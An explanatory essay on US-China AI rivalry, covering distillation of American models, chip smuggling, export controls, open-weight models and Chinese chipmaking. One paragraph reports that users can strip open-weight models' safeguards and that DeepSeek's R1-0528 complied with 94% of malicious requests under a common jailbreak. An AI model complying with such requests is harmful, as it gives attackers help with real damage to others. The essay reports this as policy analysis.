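On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers everywhere do use distillation, often to make cheaper versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing systems.

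Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic blamed distillation for its Chinese rivals' rapid progress when asking for tighter export controls. Companies can make distillation harder by spotting suspicious patterns of questions and closing accounts. One of the Business Times' sources said such safeguards had already helped delay Z.AI's model.

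tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do by themselves from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down to work on safety. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, it would slow down too, and the United States could afford to be careful. If it depends mainly on Chinese talent and chips, American caution would use up the lead. The present gap of three months could fit either case.

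Smuggling is the other main way around export controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China.

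In June, Huang had told shareholders that data centres built on smuggled chips were unworkable (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). The claim has some merit, because a large data centre needs spare parts and technical support for years. But buyers evidently thought the chips were worth the trouble. Huang's testimony also doesn't establish how many chips got through, which matters more than whether any did. A few hundred would do little to help China train a frontier model, though they would be plenty for running one.

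### What open weights do to rules about values

An AI company that refuses dangerous customers achieves little once any developer has published the weights of a comparable model. A member of a doomsday sect can download them without telling anyone what the sect believes.

Running a published model takes few chips. A model with 750 billion parameters, like the one behind Z.AI's GLM-5.4, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a single server with eight of them is enough, and a customer can rent such a server. The November rule on remote computing applies starting at about 760 chips.

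A rule based on values therefore works only until open-weight models catch up. If Raschka and Epoch AI are right, that took about three months for general ability in late 2026, and six or seven for cyberattacks. That time may still help defenders. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A half-year delay before attackers get similar help could prevent a lot of damage, if people install the fixes. Biological threats are harder to prepare for, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling masks takes longer than updating software.

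Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and some models have weak ones to begin with. Anthropic cites tests by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. It also says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise such figures, though it did not run the tests itself.

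American officials can't fix this by choosing their customers more carefully, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Those companies may publish less in future, as Anthropic observes that some now keep their best models closed. For now, a fanatical group's access to a nearly up-to-date model depends largely on developers in Beijing and Hangzhou to whom the United States is trying to deny chips.

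### How denied countries respond

A country denied a technology has a reason to make its own. Tao reports that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, China's largest contract chipmaker, raised its monthly capacity for chips of all kinds by about 10% in the year to September 2026. Chinese analysts told the Global Times that processors from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle much of the work of running finished models, and that a halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Training new models is harder for these processors, and Xiang named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

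Anthropic doubts that the controls have done much to help China's chip industry. China's large subsidy programmes began years before the controls, and an analysis Anthropic cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huang's worry about Huawei concerns a longer period, in which revenue from a protected market could pay for better factories. Rhodium Group's scenarios show why this matters by estimating how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms.

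| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access to China on negotiated terms | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the larger gap in every column. But strict controls with fast Chinese growth lead to the same fivefold gap in 2030 as negotiated sales with slow growth. If strict controls caused the faster growth, the United States would have a bigger lead in the years before 2030 but no advantage from them by then. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2028 could reasonably accept that, but someone who expects them in the 2030s should be more worried about Huawei.

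Countries denied advanced AI can also turn to one another. After Western governments restricted chip sales to Russia in 2022, Russia bought most of its imported chips through China and Hong Kong. China has few advanced AI chips to spare now, so it is unlikely to equip Iran or North Korea on a large scale soon. If its factories improve, it could sell to any government that Washington refuses, and American officials would lose the ability to attach conditions.

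The effect on safety cooperation is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that the prospects for talks with China are best when the United States has a large lead. A country that is far behind might welcome rules that also bind the leader, or it might suspect that the rules are meant to keep it behind. China has also dropped security talks over other disputes, as in July 2024, when it suspended arms control discussions with the United States in protest at weapons sales to Taiwan. Yet that November, with the chip controls still in force, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise required little of either side, and China would give up far more if it agreed that Moonshot or DeepSeek should stop publishing its best weights, since free models are one of the main ways Chinese companies win users abroad.
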